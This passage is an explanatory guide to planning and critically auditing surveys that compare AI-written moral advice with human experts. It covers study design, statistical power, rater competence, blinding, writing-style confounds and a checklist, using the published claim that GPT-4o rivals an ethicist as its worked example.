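A team can estimate these quantities in a pilot and then simulate the whole survey many times to see how often it would detect the difference of interest. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes a website that does a similar calculation for studies that sample both people and items.

The simulation can give the wrong answer if its assumptions are wrong. Meincke and colleagues calculated that their second experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 65%, but the interval they later reported for the effect of naming the sources implies a chance of about 45%. Even if every choice had been independent, the chance would have been only about two in three. They still found a significant effect because it was larger than 5 points, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

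A workable order for planning is:

1. Write down which people and which questions the claim covers, and the smallest difference that would matter. For a claim of no difference, this is the equivalence margin.
2. Draw the questions at random from real ones, and aim for 100 rather than 20.
3. Decide on ratings per answer. A few are enough for an overall win rate. For scores of individual answers, put the pilot's ICC into the Spearman–Brown formula.
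4. Work out how many independent choices the test needs, and multiply by the design effect. Add more raters if weighting the sample will reduce its precision.
5. Give each rater about ten items, and recruit more people before asking anyone to do more.
6. If the survey compares groups, give them the same questions and test the difference between them directly.
7. Publish the numbers of raters, questions and choices, the ICC, and the individual ratings with an anonymous code for each rater, so that others can repeat the analysis.

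## Checking a published claim that AI rivals an expert ethicist

The checks that help researchers plan a survey also help readers judge a published one. Nearly all of them apply to the claim in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). The study compared OpenAI's GPT models with ordinary Americans and with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the columnist whose advice the Wharton experiments also used.

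The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They rated the AI's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with the AI more often, though the differences were small. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, by a margin that Dillion and colleagues call slight in their abstract. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

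As with the groups of raters in the first Wharton experiment, only a direct test could show that the result on nuance differs from the others. Without one, we can't conclude that raters noticed the philosopher's strength in nuance.

### The claim and the headlines

The word "perceived" in the title limits the claim to what raters thought, which is what ratings can show. The Decoder's headline omits that word and refers to "human experts", although the comparison was with one columnist. An earlier draft of the paper also went further than the title. Scientific American quotes its claim that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", which lay ratings could not establish.

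Even the published abstract slightly overstates the findings when it suggests that people may increasingly view AI as a source of moral expertise. A single survey can't show a trend. The raters also weren't told that any of the advice came from AI, so they were judging texts, not AI as an adviser. Participants in a study by Aharoni and colleagues had just preferred GPT-4's answers, yet their average willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice was only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

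The title therefore passes the first check, and the headline fails it.

### Competence, sample and screening

A high score for being "correct" is evidence of sound advice only if the raters could recognise good moral reasoning, and there is some reason to doubt that they could. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 12 professional philosophers and 22 people from Prolific respond to new moral scenarios by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and saying what else they would want to know. Another 586 people compared pairs of responses drawn from these writers and six language models. The philosophers did not score significantly higher than the lay writers on any of the five tasks.

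Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or lay raters may be unable to tell that they are. The design also favored the lay writers, because for each scenario the researchers kept the best of about five lay responses but the best of only three by philosophers. And the raters agreed less than the figures suggest. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular response in a pair, but if eight people chose at random, the more popular response would get 64% on average.

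So the competence of Dillion and colleagues' raters is unproven. Their ratings are evidence of perceived quality, as the title implies.

The sample is weaker. Scientific American reports that the 900 raters were recruited online. If they came from an opt-in panel, the usual errors of such panels could create or hide a slight lead. The sample is good enough to show that many Americans who take surveys find GPT-4o's advice at least comparable to Appiah's, but not to show whose advice Americans as a whole would rate higher.

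Poor screening is unlikely to explain the lead, since careless raters would have made it smaller. But raters who asked a chatbot for its opinion could have enlarged it, and even a few would matter when the lead is slight. Readers can check the methods section for the number of people each rule removed. Aharoni and colleagues clearly report that 363 people began, 64 didn't finish and 13 failed a check, which left 286.

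A study can list checks that are easy to pass. Kilov and colleagues asked raters to select the second of two options, which someone clicking at random would do half the time. Nobody failed, so few people can have been clicking at random, but anyone who skimmed the responses and read only that instruction would have passed. The researchers also looked for people who finished in under 30 seconds, which would catch only those who averaged less than 1.2 seconds on each of the 25 judgements.

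### Blinding

Dillion and colleagues hid the sources, but The Decoder reports that participants in both experiments often identified the AI's texts. The imperfect blinding probably didn't create GPT-4o's lead. In experiments by Garcia and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues, people were less favourable to texts they believed or knew to be an AI's, so raters who recognised GPT-4o would more likely have marked it down.

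The same evidence suggests that a slight lead might disappear if people knew whose advice they were reading, which matters for anyone who wants to offer an ethics chatbot to the public.

### Did the writing style win?

GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. According to The Decoder, this could partly explain its higher ratings but was not the only factor. A dispute over the study by Aharoni and colleagues better shows how much style might matter.

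Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and half broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act, while the researchers kept GPT-4's first answer every time. American adults then compared the two answers on ten qualities, with the option of expressing no preference.

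The table shows eight of the ten qualities. A lead of 3 means that, over ten pairs, the average participant chose the AI's answer three more times than the student's.

| Quality | AI's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Agreed with more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Written by a better person | 1.1 |
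| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, with r = 0.64. Their test ranks participants by how far they leaned towards either source, and r is the test's z-score divided by the square root of the number of participants (10.88 / √286). It is high when most people lean the same way, even if each leans only a little. The median lead across all ten qualities was 1.4 pairs out of ten, equivalent to winning 5.7 to 4.3 if there were no ties. It is fair to call this a large effect or a modest lead, but most readers who see "large effect" will picture a bigger lead than this.

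*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the AI's advantage to style. Its abstract summarises the original experiment but gives no method or result for the reply's own claim. The original data do offer that claim some support. GPT-4's answers were 25% longer on average, and its lead was greatest for intelligence and rationality, traits that formal writing can suggest. It had no lead for compassion.

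The questions also made it easy for style to affect the ratings. Hardly anyone disputes that armed robbery is wrong, so two answers about it will differ mainly in how they explain why. The student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man" and called the victim hard-working, a detail that wasn't in the scenario. GPT-4 wrote of a "right to safety and personal autonomy", which sounds more educated but also names the principle that the robber violated. A rater could have preferred it for either reason. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledged this problem and recommended repeating the test with more closely matched answers.

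The experiments by Kilov and colleagues count against style as the whole explanation. They scored each source with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength β for each one from its wins and losses:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

On 12 scenarios taken from earlier research, GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the lay writers at identifying what mattered morally, so it would beat them about 58% of the time. None of the six models did significantly worse than the lay writers on any task. The researchers then used 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been ahead of the lay writers at identifying what mattered, now scored 0.35 below them, so it would beat them only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the lay writers.

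The same models answered the same five questions in both experiments but lost their lead in the second, so lay raters don't always favour AI text. This suggests that raters weren't simply responding to the way AI writes, but the experiments differed in other ways. Most raters in the first were North American and most in the second were British, and different lay people wrote the human responses. The responses were also broken into parts, which may leave less room for attractive prose than a newspaper column does.

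Style could therefore explain part of the lead in Dillion and colleagues' study, and perhaps most of it, because the lead is so small.

### Fifty dilemmas and one columnist

Fifty dilemmas is a good number for this kind of study. Aharoni and colleagues used 10, and the Wharton experiments used 20. If the AI's win rate varied between dilemmas as much as it did in the Wharton data, the choice of dilemmas alone would add a margin of error of about 9 points with 10 dilemmas, 7 with 20 and 4 with 50. These figures are only a rough guide because Dillion and colleagues collected ratings rather than choices. Readers should also check that the analysis treats the dilemmas as a sample.

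The study is narrowest in its comparison answers, because it used 50 dilemmas but only one ethicist. The contracts professors differed so much that a survey using one of them could have found a lopsided result or a tie. The ratings show how GPT-4o compares with Appiah's column, but very little about how it compares with ethicists in general.

A newspaper column is also an odd test of ethical skill, because its author has to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. If so, a low rating may reflect how hard the advice is to accept on a quick reading.

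In the experiment with 501 raters, the human competitors were other participants. Kilov and colleagues call comparison with the general population a relatively low bar, and they raised it by keeping only the best lay responses. A survey that uses typical responses tests whether AI explains itself better than people who may have been paid little for their answers.

### Who could certify moral advice?

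Using lay raters may not be a weakness, though this audit has treated it as one so far. Nobody can check moral advice against a reference book, as they can a drug dose, and it isn't obvious that anyone else is better able to judge it.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, no such standard can be treated as the truth, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems.

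A majority vote can't reliably produce a consistent view either. Suppose three people consider whether Ann must lend her brother money, and all agree that she must if she promised to and can afford it, but not otherwise. One thinks both conditions hold, another thinks she promised but can't afford it, and the third thinks she can afford it but never promised. The group then finds, by two votes to one each time, that she promised, that she can afford it, and that she needn't lend the money, which contradicts the rule they all accept.

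Replacing the crowd with ethicists still leaves the problem of whose judgements to use. MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors, learned from the judgements of one medical ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that it couldn't learn from two who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. The choice of ethicist therefore determines much of the answer. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises the more basic objection that talk of artificial moral experts assumes moral expertise is possible, which is itself disputed.

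On this view, lay raters are already qualified to judge moral advice, and a different panel would be no better. They have made moral decisions all their lives, and advice is of little use to people who can't accept the reasons for it. If so, we should expect the finding that the philosophers didn't outscore lay writers.

This is a strong defence of the raters, but it undermines the claim that AI has matched an expert. If nobody can certify moral expertise, then 900 lay people can't certify GPT-4o's, and if moral expertise doesn't exist, GPT-4o can't have rivalled it. The finding that people liked and believed its advice still holds.

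The defence also applies better to verdicts than to reasoning. People who disagree about whether Ann should lend the money can still agree that an adviser misread her letter, forgot her children or gave contradictory advice. Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging a moral adviser by whether its verdicts fall within a reasonable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Training in ethics plausibly helps people spot bad arguments, even if it gives them no authority over the conclusion.

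Another reason to look past overall approval is that ratings of persuasive advice partly reflect how well it persuaded the raters. Christian Terwiesch, one of the Wharton researchers, told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good.

### A study that could separate reasoning from prose

A better test would start with about 100 unpublished dilemmas from several sources, with their irrelevant details left in. Snoswell and colleagues complain that whoever tidies a scenario has already done 99% of the model's work by removing everything that doesn't matter. Ten ethicists with different approaches and a current model would write the advice, all with the same instructions and word limit.

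Each author would argue both sides of a dilemma, such as whether Ann should lend the money. Raters could then compare two arguments for the same conclusion, so neither would win merely because raters liked its conclusion. They would also see some arguments for conclusions they reject. A rater who never finds any of those arguments good is probably reporting agreement rather than judging reasoning.

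To separate the reasoning from the prose, an editor who doesn't know the sources would reduce each piece to a plain outline of the relevant facts, the reasons they matter, and the conclusion. Some raters would see the full text and others the outline. If the AI wins 58% of the time in both forms, its advantage probably comes from its reasons. If its win rate falls to 50% with the outlines, the advantage probably comes from its prose. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a language model rephrase the human responses, or having humans rephrase the model's. This is cheaper, but the rephrasing could repair a weak argument. The outlines would also remove tact, which is part of good advice, so researchers should report both results.

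Some of the outlines should contain planted faults, such as leaving out a person whom the decision would hurt. Lay raters would have to catch these faults before anyone used their ratings as evidence about reasoning. Ethicists would judge the same outlines, answering separate questions about missing considerations, contradictions and support for the conclusion. Researchers would report the ethicists' answers by ethical approach. If both utilitarians and Kantians found that the AI overlooked fewer people, that would be much better evidence than a higher average score.

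One part of the study needs hardly any raters. Researchers can change a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as Ann's name, then one that should, such as whether she made a promise, and check whether the advice changes each time. Kilov and colleagues describe earlier work in which rewording a scenario without changing its moral content reversed models' verdicts. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that one of its researchers, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues in Nature that current tests don't prove moral competence. They also argue that public trust depends on showing how and why a model responds as it does.

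### Questions for any study of this kind

| Check | What to ask | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Do the ratings show that people like the answers, believe them, or that the answers are good? | The title names what raters did | The headline drops "perceived" or "rated" |
| Competence | Could these raters recognise a better answer? | They passed a test with known faults | The only evidence is that they agreed with one another |
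| Sample | Whom do the raters stand for? | The claim names the group that took part | A small lead on an opt-in panel becomes "the public prefers" |
| Screening | How many people did each rule remove? | The result appears with and without them | No counts |
| Blinding | Could raters tell which answers came from AI? | Researchers asked, after all the ratings | Nobody asked |
| Style | Does the lead survive when length and wording match? | Raters saw the same content in different styles | The AI's answers are longer and the paper ignores it |
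| Items | How many questions were there, and where did they come from? | Fifty or more, drawn from several sources | Thousands of raters but only ten questions |
| Comparison answer | Who wrote the human answers, and under what conditions? | Several experts with the same instructions as the AI | One expert, or people writing in a hurry |
| Size | How big is the lead in votes or scale points? | A plain figure with its interval | Only "significant" or "large effect" |
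| No difference | Could the study have detected a difference that matters? | An equivalence margin set in advance | "Could not tell them apart", from a small panel |
| Interests | Who paid, and who supplied the raters or the product? | Open data that outsiders can reanalyse | The seller of the product ran the survey alone |
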